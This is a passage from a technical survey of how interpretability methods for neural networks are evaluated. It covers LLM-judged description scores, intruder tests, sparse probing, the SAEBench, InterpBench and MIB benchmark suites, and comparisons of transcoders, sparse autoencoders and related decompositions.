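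Versions differ in how precise the prediction has to be. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses detection, in which the judge decides whether the component is active anywhere in a passage. The paper describes this as more forgiving than methods that require the exact token, since a description can score well by identifying the right kind of passage. Fuzzing tests the description at the level of tokens. In *Group-SAE* (2024), for instance, the judge has to pick out the tokens that trigger a latent.

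The score depends on the mix of passages as well as on the component. *SAEBench* (2025) tests each latent on ten random passages, two that activate it most strongly, and two sampled with a bias toward strong activation. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge who always answers "no" is right on 10 of the 14 passages (71%). Korznikov and colleagues use ten passages that activate the latent and ten that don't, so the same strategy scores 50%. A score of 0.75 would therefore barely beat always answering "no" on the *SAEBench* test, but would be respectable on the second test.

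A component may also score badly because its description is poor. Intruder detection avoids this problem by not using descriptions. The judge sees several passages that activate a component and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. With five passages, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), human and LLM judges took this test on the same 56 latents, and their accuracies correlated at 0.84, which is good evidence that an LLM can stand in for a person here. The LLM's intruder scores and detection scores correlated at only 0.59, so the two tests would rank many latents differently.

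The judge's task in an intruder test is the same for transcoders and VPD, but the passages are chosen using different definitions of "active". For transcoders, they are passages that activate a latent, while for VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues choose passages on which a subcomponent is causally important.

Sort tests measure whether a judge can tell two components apart. The judge sees passages that activate each of two randomly chosen components, then decides which of the two a new passage activates, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Two random components usually have little in common, which makes the test fairly easy. A component that responds to two unrelated topics may still pass if both topics appear among its examples and neither resembles the topics in the other component's examples.

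These tests use only the inputs that activate a component, not its effect on the network, so they can underrate components that mainly promote a certain output. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which scores fell in later layers, possibly because features there are easier to understand from their outputs. It also finds that differences in automated scores between SAE architectures are seldom statistically significant. A small difference in average score between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is more interpretable.

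### Probing for a known concept

Sparse probing works without an LLM judge. Researchers take labeled texts, where the label might be whether a passage contains a particular two-word phrase, and test how well one component or a small selected group predicts the label. A common score is the AUC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher value than a random text without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

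A high AUC doesn't mean that the component represents the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, and the best neurons reached an average AUC of 0.988. Yet the passage that activated each selected neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase, whereas 75.6% of the top passages for transcoder latents did.

Both results can hold because the phrase is rare. With an AUC of 0.988, an average text containing the phrase ranks below 1.2% of the texts without it. If the phrase occurs once in 100,000 texts, about 1,200 texts without it rank higher than the one that contains it. The neuron carries some information about the phrase, but anyone who reads its strongest examples will find something else. Probing also tests only concepts that someone has labeled, so it can't show that a component represents a concept nobody thought of.

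### Why the strongest examples flatter a component

Most of these tests need a sample of passages that activate the component. The passages with the strongest activations are the easiest to collect, but they make almost any component look more interpretable. Suppose a latent is active on 10,000 tokens of a corpus, and the 20 strongest activations are all on Polish surnames. A judge who sees only those 20 will find the latent coherent, though they are just 0.2% of the tokens that activate it. The other 9,980 might include foreign place names, misspellings and product codes.

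In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, judges found the intruder most easily when the other passages came from the top tenth of a latent's activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that how examples were sampled could change the result of a comparison. In sort tests with only the most strongly activating examples, neurons did about as well as transcoder latents, but neurons did clearly worse when the examples covered the full range of activation.

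Weak activations matter for circuit analysis too. A latent may appear in an attribution graph at a tenth of its maximum activation, and a label based on its strongest examples may not describe what it is doing on that prompt. Testing labels across the full range of activations better matches how people use the components.

Researchers can defend leaving out weak activations if they check that these contribute little to the network's behaviour. VPD's intruder scores improve sharply when Bushnaq and colleagues drop every case with a causal importance of 0.1 or less. They justify this cutoff by its small effect on the loss. The loss is 2.94 when they set masks to 1 for all subcomponents with importance above zero and to 0 for the rest, and 2.95 when they raise the threshold to 0.1.

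## Public benchmark suites and what they can score

Researchers who propose a decomposition usually choose the models, texts and tests themselves, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Public benchmark suites standardize these choices. *SAEBench* scores SAEs, and *InterpBench* (2024) scores methods for finding circuits. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), scores both circuits and learned features. All three appeared before SPD and VPD, and none was designed for transcoders or parameter decompositions.

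### Eight tests for sparse autoencoders

Three of the eight tests in *SAEBench* are familiar: reconstruction, description-based interpretability and sparse probing. The other five check whether an SAE keeps separate concepts in separate latents.

- Feature absorption looks for latents with arbitrary gaps. A latent for "starts with S" might miss 5% of such words because more specific latents already cover them. Sparse training encourages this, since it is cheaper to activate one latent than two.
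- RAVEL swaps latents between entities, such as Paris and Tokyo. The aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still predicts that Parisians speak French.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on gender when it predicts professions. The test deletes the latents most closely tied to gender and measures how far accuracy recovers.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents tied to one class, such as one profession, and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.
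- Unlearning suppresses latents tied to hazardous biology and checks that the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest.

The developers trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Other researchers can run the code on their own SAEs. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, all eight tests take just under two hours per SAE, after about two and a half hours of preparation whose results later runs can reuse. The suite gives no overall score, because any weighting of the tests would be arbitrary.

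The main result is that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested groups of latents from general to specific, came first on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at the usual sparsities, even though they reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. On SCR and absorption, the hierarchical designs led by 30 to 40%. So ranking SAEs by reconstruction error can give a different order than ranking them by how well they separate concepts. The SCR advantage didn't appear on Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents professions and demographics only weakly.

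Part of this result now looks doubtful. Chanin (2026), who also worked on the suite, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable. For TPP with 50 deleted latents, they must differ by 0.083, though the average score was only 0.094. The most stable test was sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, where a difference of 0.004 was enough with a single latent.

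A score can be repeatable without measuring how good an SAE is. To test this, Chanin generated activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 SAEs on them, so that each SAE's true quality was known. Sparse probing did fairly well. On tasks involving features the SAEs had room to learn, its rank correlation with the accuracy of the learned directions was between 0.48 and 0.87. TPP with ten deleted latents had a correlation of about zero. SCR with ten deleted latents gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and with 500 its correlation was −0.64. On Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP scores with 500 deleted latents both fell as SAEs trained, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse.

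Chanin recommends dropping both tests. Without them, the case for Matryoshka SAEs rests on sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption, and the audit did not cover absorption. Similar SAEs are even harder to compare. When Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, only 7 of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly beyond chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, including SCR with ten deleted latents, a different variant did best with each of the three training seeds.

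### Transformers with a known circuit

Real language models have no known correct circuits to score a method against, so *InterpBench* provides 86 small transformers whose circuits are known in advance. Most are based on short programs that the Tracr compiler can turn into transformer weights. Compiled weights look quite unlike trained ones, so the developers instead train an ordinary transformer to follow each program's steps.

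The training method, called interchange intervention training, swaps intermediate values. Suppose a program marks every "x" in a sequence and then computes the share of "x" so far. The developers assign the marking step to one MLP and the averaging step to one attention head. They run the program on one sequence but substitute the marks from a second sequence, which gives a new answer. They then run the transformer on the first sequence, replace the assigned MLP's activation with its activation on the second, and train the transformer to give that new answer.

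On its own, this procedure still allows components with no assigned step to influence the output. The strict version also swaps the activations of those components and trains the transformer to keep its output unchanged. According to *InterpBench*, strict training produced transformers that correctly implement the intended circuits, while the original procedure did not.

A researcher can then run a circuit-finding method on these transformers and compare the result with the true circuit. In the original tests, ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output, did substantially better than two versions of subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients and needs much less computation.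 The developers treat the suite as a minimum standard that a method should meet before anyone trusts it on a large model. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since each transformer is very small and performs only one task.

### Circuits in pretrained models

MIB tests methods mainly on four pretrained models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. Its tasks are two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, school science questions from the ARC dataset, and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. MIB has two tracks, each with its own leaderboard and private test set.

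In the circuit track, a method assigns an importance score to each connection between attention heads and MLPs. The evaluators keep the most important 0.1% of connections, then 0.2%, and so on up to 50%. They replace the activations carried by the rest with those from a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with the names exchanged. They then measure $m$, the gap between the model's scores for the original answer and for the counterfactual answer, and calculate

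$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every connection replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Mueller and colleagues combine the results for circuits $C_k$ that keep a proportion $k$ of the connections into two scores:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk.$$

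The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits for favouring the right answer, even when they favour it more strongly than the full model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the full model, so 0 is best. For example, let $f$ be 0.5 for circuits with under 10% of the connections and 1.2 for all larger ones. CPR is then 1.13, higher than the full model's 1, while CMD is 0.23.

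Both integrals give equal weight to equal ranges of $k$, so circuits with under 1% of the connections cover only 1% of the range, and excelling at very sparse explanations barely affects a method's score. The CMD, as the evaluators approximate it, is 0.75 if circuits with up to half of the connections recover nothing. Randomly chosen circuits scored 0.68 to 0.75.

The best baseline overall was a version of EAP-IG, with a CMD between 0.00 and 0.22 on every model and task. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known IOI circuit, following *InterpBench*, and used AUC to measure how well each method distinguished the circuit's true connections from the others. Two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81. Measuring each connection's effect exactly, by replacing it and rerunning the model, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores. But this exact method had the best CMD on GPT-2,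 at 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that the effects of single connections may poorly predict the effect of removing many together.

### Learned features against neurons

The second track tests whether a set of features holds a particular concept. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model stores a "carry" value. An evaluator runs the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, but inserts the supposed carry features from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If these features hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer. Entrants submit a function that turns an activation into features, the inverse function, and a list of the features that hold the concept.

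One baseline, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns directions for the concept, with the hypothesis as supervision. Two others each learn a mask that selects from existing features, one from the latents of a public SAE and the other from the activation's own dimensions. Mueller and colleagues call these dimensions "neurons", but here they are entries of the residual stream, not the MLP neurons that transcoders replace. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation. The table gives four of the results for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

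| Concept | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, colour questions | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the answer, ARC (Easy) | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Carry in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Country of a city (RAVEL) | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |

Mueller and colleagues tested both neurons and SAE latents on 16 combinations of model and concept. Neurons scored higher in all 16, by about 7 points on average. When each method was scored at its best layer instead, SAE latents scored higher in three of the 16, each time by one point.

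SAE latents may still be better than neurons for some purposes. The track scores only the accuracy of the swaps, not how few features the mask selects. *SAEBench* limits a probe to a handful of units, and under that limit every SAE clearly beat the residual stream's own dimensions. Latents may therefore help a person find a concept in one place without helping a learned mask that can combine many dimensions.

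Later entries raised the top scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that two nonlinear extensions of DAS raised the score for a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues warn that sufficiently flexible functions can find a concept that the model doesn't use. A leaderboard that rewards only successful swaps gives entrants a reason to submit such functions.

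### What a circuit score depends on

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested how far conclusions about circuits depend on the researcher's choices. They trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Of the nine tasks, four needed one proof rule and five combined several. The networks ranged from dense to 90% sparse (90% of their weights were zero), with three training runs at each of five sparsity levels.

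They extracted three kinds of circuit from these networks. The first was a compact set of components that preserved the right answer when everything else was removed. The second also included the components that read, write and route information around that behaviour. The third was what remained after pruning the network up to a fixed loss. They then tested whether a dense network and a 75% sparse one shared a circuit. The overlap was low, and sometimes close to a random baseline, when measured by groups of connections. The same circuits overlapped heavily when compared by their ten highest-scoring attention heads, but only if a fixed rule broke ties between heads.

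The rule for breaking ties can greatly change the measured overlap between the two networks' top ten heads. Suppose the same 30 of each network's 1,024 heads tie for the top score. Taking the first ten by position selects the same ten in both networks, which looks like perfect agreement. Picking ten of the 30 at random for each network would give only about three heads in common on average.

Other conclusions were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked circuits from networks with different training histories by size. The rankings agreed between repeated extractions of the compact circuit, and for the two broader circuits they did not depend on how attention heads were represented. Sheng and Fu also removed the components that appeared in the circuits for combined proofs but not in those for the single rules. In the sparse network, this reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but largely preserved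 it on the single-rule tasks.

MIB removes some of this freedom by fixing the counterfactual prompts, the replacement method and the range of circuit sizes, but its rankings still depend on those choices. On IOI in GPT-2, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it used the same counterfactual replacements as the evaluation, and 0.29 when it used average activations. The rule for selecting connections also affects the results. Arad and colleagues describe an entry that kept EAP-IG's scoring but changed the selection rule. Its CPR on IOI in Llama was 2.39, compared with 2.08 for the better EAP-IG baseline, but its CMD on the colour questions in Llama was worse, at 0.45 compared with about 0.14.

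A leaderboard rank therefore reflects the whole procedure, including its selection rule, and not only the method the entry is named after. A good CMD also does not establish that a circuit is unique, since two entries could score equally well but share few connections. Publishing the overlap between entries, and between repeated runs of the same entry, could reveal such cases.

Toolkits make it easier to vary these choices. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a library from the company Lexsi Labs with 13 circuit-finding algorithms and six diagnostics. They report several checks instead of one score because, in earlier work they cite, changing the replacement method reversed the ranking of algorithms. Unlike MIB and *InterpBench*, the library also accepts a user's own data. Only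 six of the algorithms have been tested across several model families. CircuitKIT leads the paper's comparison with rival tools, but that comparison uses CircuitKIT's own list of features.

### Admitting transcoders and parameter decompositions

*SAEBench* is a suite for SAEs, but several of its tests would work for transcoders with little change. Sparse probing and the interpretability test need only a latent's activations, which transcoders also have. The tests that edit latents need more work, because an SAE writes back to the place it reads from, while a transcoder writes to an MLP's output. In the Paris example, swapping transcoder latents would change what one MLP adds to the residual stream and leave everything from earlier layers in place. A low score might mean only that the model had stored the fact elsewhere. For a CLT, the edit would have to reach every layer the latent writes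 to.

MIB's feature track accepts SAEs, although it formally requires an invertible function and an SAE's reconstruction is only approximate. A transcoder doesn't fit the format, because its decoder predicts the MLP's output instead of reconstructing the activation its encoder read. To include transcoders, the track would have to allow features that are read in one place and written in another. The circuit track takes importance scores for heads, MLPs and individual dimensions, and doesn't support learned components. Adding transcoder latents would require error nodes like those in attribution graphs, and a new measure of circuit size, because MIB counts one dimension as a fixed fraction of a module's connections.

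None of the three suites accepts a parameter decomposition, and neither does CircuitKIT, whose shared format records scores for nodes or neurons. MIB's circuit track would probably be the easiest to adapt. Each subcomponent could be a node, and a VPD decomposition with its remainder included would exactly match the full model when every node is active. Evaluators would have to choose between replacing a subcomponent's activity with its counterfactual value, as MIB does for other components, and scaling down its weights, as VPD does in training. For *SAEBench*, a researcher could probe causal importances instead of latent activations, but the reconstruction test would need a new target because subcomponents do not reconstruct an activation.

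Researchers could train a transcoder or a parameter decomposition on the transformers in *InterpBench*, but the benchmark's ground truth specifies only which heads and MLPs carry out each step, not which directions in their weights do so. Researchers could use it to detect a decomposition that relies on the wrong layer, but not to check whether the parts within the right layer are correct. To check those parts, they have used toy models whose individual weight vectors are known.

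## Transcoders compared with sparse autoencoders

Transcoders began as a variant of the SAE, and early comparisons tested whether changing the target made performance worse. A transcoder has the harder task because it must predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, while an SAE placed after the MLP receives the output it has to reconstruct. One might therefore expect transcoders to need more active latents for the same accuracy, or to learn latents that are harder for people to interpret.

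### The first comparison, in 2024

Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. For each model, they trained several SAEs on an MLP's outputs and several transcoders on its inputs and outputs, varying the sparsity penalty to get a range of L0 values. They then replaced the MLP's output with each reconstruction and measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text.

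At the same L0, the transcoders' loss was equal to or lower than the SAEs' on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. But the set-up favoured transcoders in one respect, because Dunefsky and colleagues saved computation by tuning the learning rate on transcoders only and using it for both methods. They acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders. The result is therefore good evidence that transcoders do no worse than SAEs on this measure, but weaker evidence that they do better.

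The researchers judged the latents' interpretability themselves. They took 50 random latents from a transcoder in layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the MLP's inputs at the same layer, so that both methods had the same input. They shuffled the latents and looked at the text that activated each one most strongly, without knowing which method it came from.

| Verdict | Transcoder | SAE |
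|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

Raters found 41 of the transcoder's 50 latents interpretable and 38 of the SAE's 50, a difference well within chance. Of these interpretable latents, 16 of the SAE's and six of the transcoder's seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. That difference would be unusual by chance, but it comes from one layer of one model, and the raters saw only the strongest examples, which make both methods look better than they are.

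The main reason to prefer transcoders is the fixed connection between latents in different layers. Dunefsky and colleagues tested its usefulness with "blind case studies", in which they tried to work out what a latent responds to without reading any text that activates it. One method was to multiply the latent's read vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary to find the tokens that would directly activate it most.

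In one study, researchers tried to work out what a transcoder latent in layer 8 of GPT-2 small responds to without seeing the prompt. The latent's strongest inputs came from earlier latents for semicolons at the current token and, through attention, from latents for an opening bracket, surnames and years such as 1973 at earlier tokens. The researchers guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in citations with several references. Its top examples did include semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". SAEs don't allow this kind of reasoning from the weights.

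In a second study, Dunefsky and colleagues used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small tends to continue with a later year. They kept only the most variable latents of a layer-10 transcoder. A handful of latents recovered most of the model's performance, and with fewer than 24 components, latents did better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply, apparently because it promoted all years about equally. Even the full transcoder performed slightly worse than the original layer.

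### What a skip connection adds

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (EleutherAI, 2025) compared transcoders and sparse autoencoders trained on the same models and data, and found that transcoder latents were more interpretable. It also introduced the skip transcoder, which had lower error than the standard transcoder.

The skip matrix helps because a transcoder with 32 active latents can respond to small changes in its input along at most 32 directions. A ReLU MLP is a linear map plus a constant as long as the same neurons stay active, and this map can involve hundreds of independent directions. For example, if a layer passes 100 numbers on unchanged, a skip matrix reproduces it exactly with no latents active, while a plain transcoder with ten active latents has to build each output from ten directions.

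The skip connection's matrix also takes little memory to store. In the later comparison on Llama-3.2-3B described below, it added about 10 million parameters to a transcoder of 604 million. However, L0 doesn't count this dense matrix, so if a skip transcoder reaches a lower error than an SAE at the same L0, some of the improvement may come from the matrix. The finding that transcoder latents are more interpretable doesn't depend on the skip connection, but it relies on automated scores, and a latent can score well on those without matching anything the network uses.

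### A language model with known neurons

The Sparse Transformer allows a direct check on that last point. Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer language model with a residual stream of 256 numbers on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but a TopK step keeps only the eight largest activations on each token:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\bigr)$$

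Every MLP output is a sum of at most eight columns of $V_{\text{out}}$, which are the known write vectors. The read vectors, which are the rows of $V_{\text{in}}$, determine which neurons contribute.

These neurons are a useful reference only if they are easier to interpret than those of ordinary networks. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 random neurons and use the descriptions to predict where each would be active. Its accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Accuracy was 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary dense model with the same language-modelling loss and 0.667 for those in a dense model of the same width, so the improvement comes mostly from sparsity rather than the extra neurons. Small groups of neurons also accounted for individual predictions. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough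 to keep 95% of the probability of "eat". A circuit of at most 50 neurons reached this level for 15 of 16 such prompts, with a median size of 12.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer's MLP. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active per token, the same numbers as the MLP. The transcoder's normalised squared error was 0.01 and the SAE's was 0.038. The transcoder also recovered the true write vectors better, with an MMCS (the average similarity of each true vector to its closest learned one) of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's decoder. In a second set of runs, they varied the sparsity and the activation function and averaged the results over three random seeds.

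| Setting | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | MMCS, transcoder | MMCS, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder did better than the SAE in every setting, and its lower error doesn't fully explain its better recovery. The transcoder with four active latents and the SAE with sixteen had almost the same error (0.024 and 0.025), but the transcoder's recovery score was 0.661 and the SAE's was 0.469. This is the clearest evidence so far that predicting a layer's output from its input finds different latents than reconstructing the output does, and that the transcoder's latents are closer to the layer's own units.

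### How much 0.709 recovers

The transcoder's cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. A learned vector at that angle to the true one has only about half of its squared length along the true direction. For comparison, 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score roughly 0.24, by a standard approximation.

An average of 0.71 could arise in quite different ways. Most neurons may have been recovered about equally badly, or half may have had a near-perfect match of 0.98 and the rest only 0.44. The second case would be much better for anyone using transcoders, since half of the latents would be trustworthy.

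The read vectors scored worse, at 0.564, or an angle of about 56 degrees. Circuit analysis multiplies one latent's write vector by another's read vector, so errors in either affect the result. The SAE has no comparable score because its encoder reads the MLP's output, not the input that activated the neurons.

The transcoder recovers the vectors incompletely despite an error of only 1%, probably in part because reconstruction error and MMCS weight neurons differently. A neuron active on one token in 10,000 contributes very little to the average error, but it counts as much in MMCS as a neuron active 40 times as often. Neurons that are almost never active explain little of the shortfall, however, because they make up only about 3.5% of the model's neurons. A transcoder that found none of them could still have an MMCS of about 0.97. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that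 a transcoder has found the right latents, even in a network where the right latents exist.

### Does the test favour transcoders?

The Sparse Transformer's MLP has the same form as a TopK transcoder, which is an unusually close match between a test problem and the method being tested. A transcoder with eight active latents could copy $V_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\text{out}}$ and make no error.

Korznikov and colleagues give two replies. The first is that the network also suits the SAE, because every output is a sparse sum of vectors from a fixed set of 8,192, and the SAE could learn the ideal decoder. But this addresses only the decoder. The encoder must identify, in a single linear step, which eight vectors produced a given sum. Because 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions inevitably overlap, an SAE with the ideal decoder might still select the wrong ones. The transcoder instead reads the MLP's input,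 where the true read vectors always select the right eight.

Their second reply is the table above, which shows that a transcoder with four or sixteen active latents, or with BatchTopK or Matryoshka training, still has an MMCS at least 1.5 times the SAE's, even though it no longer has exactly the same form as the MLP. This rules out the narrowest version of the objection, that the transcoder scored higher only because it could copy the layer's selection rule. The broader version still applies, because all these transcoders, like the network, consist of 8,192 units, each with one read vector and one write vector. In an ordinary MLP, many neurons are active at once, and there may be no sparse set of units for a transcoder to find.

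In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which has 8,192. The dense MLP did so with an error of 0.078. Each of its neurons became a mixture of many sparse ones, and it took about 150 sparse neurons to account for 80% of a dense neuron's association with the sparse layer's neurons. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. Each dense neuron's weight vectors also resembled a weighted average of the corresponding sparse neurons' vectors, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled baseline.

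A dense layer can therefore be a compressed version of a wide, sparse one, as in the superposition account, but this doesn't show that the dense layers of ordinary language models arose this way. A harder test would train transcoders and sparse autoencoders on the dense imitation and check whether they recover the neurons of the sparse original. The correct neurons would still be known, but the network would no longer resemble a transcoder. The test would still cover only one layer of a very small model of children's stories.

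### A matched comparison on an image model

Transcoders and SAEs differ most in error on the network that most resembles a transcoder, and only slightly on a large image generator. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained both on FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns random noise into a picture over several denoising steps. Its early blocks process the image and the text prompt in separate streams, each with its own MLP.

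Mazur and colleagues compared transcoders and SAEs on both streams at an early, a middle and a late block. In each of these six cases, they trained three transcoders and three SAEs with the same architecture and training set-up, so only the input differed. Both were also given the current denoising step, because the MLP's inputs change greatly from step to step. Without it, the text-stream transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active latents. At matched L0, the transcoders' error was comparable to the SAEs' or modestly lower in all six cases.

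This comparison is cleaner than the one from 2024 and supports the same conclusion, that transcoders do no worse than sparse autoencoders on sparsity and error. It doesn't measure whether transcoder latents are easier to interpret.

Mazur and colleagues also tested whether tracing connections between latents has a practical use. The model tends to draw some objects in their usual colour whatever the prompt asks for, so a request for a white stop sign produces a red one. Suppressing one latent for "red" raised the share of images with the requested colour from 36.2% to 56.2%. The researchers then suppressed three more latents as well and compared ways of choosing them. Choosing them from an attribution graph raised the share to 82.1%. Choosing latents that tended to be active together with the "red" latent, a method that would work just as well for an SAE, raised it to 76.7%. The difference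 between these two results is not statistically significant.

The graph's latents spoiled the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the rival choice. One annotator labelled the images without knowing the condition, and the graph's latents had already worked well on three of the eight prompts. The same pattern appeared on two other image models, where an AI model judged the images. This is modest evidence that the connections between transcoder latents carry information that activations alone do not.

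### Whole matrices as units

If the trouble with transcoders is that a few active latents can only respond along a few directions, another remedy is to make each unit larger. Two groups arrived at this idea independently in 2025. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference, call their version a Mixture of Decoders (MxD). It keeps a hidden layer of the same size as the original MLP's, with all its neurons available, and passes the hidden vector $z$ through a few of many possible output matrices:

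$$\mathrm{MxD}(x) = \sum_{n} a_n\,W_n^\top z, \qquad W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n)$$

A TopK step on the input computes the coefficients $a_n$ and leaves only $K$ of them nonzero. Each matrix $W_n$ is called an expert. Storing tens of thousands of matrices would be impossible, so all experts share the matrix $D$, and each has only its own vector $c_n$, which rescales each entry of the output. If the shared part produces $(4,2)$, an expert with $c_n=(1,0.5)$ turns it into $(4,1)$, and one with $c_n=(0,3)$ turns it into $(0,6)$. If $c_n$ has no zeros, $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$, so even one active expert can respond along as many directions as $D$ allows.

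Oldfield and colleagues compared MxDs with transcoders and skip transcoders on GPT-2, two Pythia models and Llama-3.2-3B, giving MxDs the same total number of parameters as plain transcoders. At every level of sparsity, the model's loss was lower when an MxD replaced the MLP than when either kind of transcoder did, and it hardly rose as they cut the number of active experts. The MxDs' reconstruction error was also up to ten times smaller. On 24 probing tasks from *SAEBench*, single experts predicted labelled concepts about as well as transcoder latents. The researchers also steered text generation with 100 units of each kind, and LLM judges gave the text similar scores for fluency and for a shared theme.

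The gain in accuracy looks smaller once the shared parts are counted. If one expert were active on every token with a constant coefficient, the formula would reduce to an ordinary dense MLP as large as the original. An MxD could then copy the layer exactly with an L0 of 1, but this would explain nothing about how the layer works. Trained MxDs partly resemble this case because they develop one shared expert that performs a common transformation on all tokens. Oldfield and colleagues consider this useful because it lets the other experts specialise, and they report that MxDs trained without a shared expert are only slightly less accurate.

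### Mixtures of low-rank transforms

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary report from the AI company Anthropic, describe a related design called MOLT. They were dissatisfied with how transcoders break up a computation. On addition problems, their transcoders had learned a sort of lookup table, with latents for particular sums such as a 6 and a 9 giving a final digit of 5, although other research suggests that language models add numbers by a more general geometric method. A MOLT replaces the write vector of each latent with a matrix:

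$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\,U_tV_t\,x$$

The first factor determines whether transform $t$ is active and how strongly. The product $U_tV_t$ is a matrix of limited rank that acts directly on the input. Unlike MxD experts, the transforms share no parameters. The best results came from a mix of ranks, with 16 transforms of rank 32 for every one of rank 512, and intermediate numbers of transforms at the ranks between.

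On the middle layer of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, MOLTs had much lower error than transcoders with the same number of parameters and the same L0. The smallest MOLTs even did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation (32 times the parameters and 32 times the training steps). Lindsey and colleagues add that the largest transcoders, with about 10 million latents, may have been poorly tuned. On a different, 18-layer model, the Jacobians of MOLTs also matched those of the original MLP better, as measured by cosine similarity. Transcoders got worse on this measure as they grew.

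Both sets of results count an expert or a transform as one active unit. The table shows the size of such a unit for a residual stream with 768 dimensions and an original MLP with 3,072 neurons. The figures come from the formulas and exclude biases.

| Method | One active unit | Parameters specific to the unit | Dense parameters used on every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | A latent | 1,536 | 0 |
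| Skip transcoder | A latent | 1,536 | 589,824 |
| MxD | An expert | 1,536 | 4,718,592 |
| MOLT | A transform of rank 32 to 512 | 49,920 to 787,200 | 0 |

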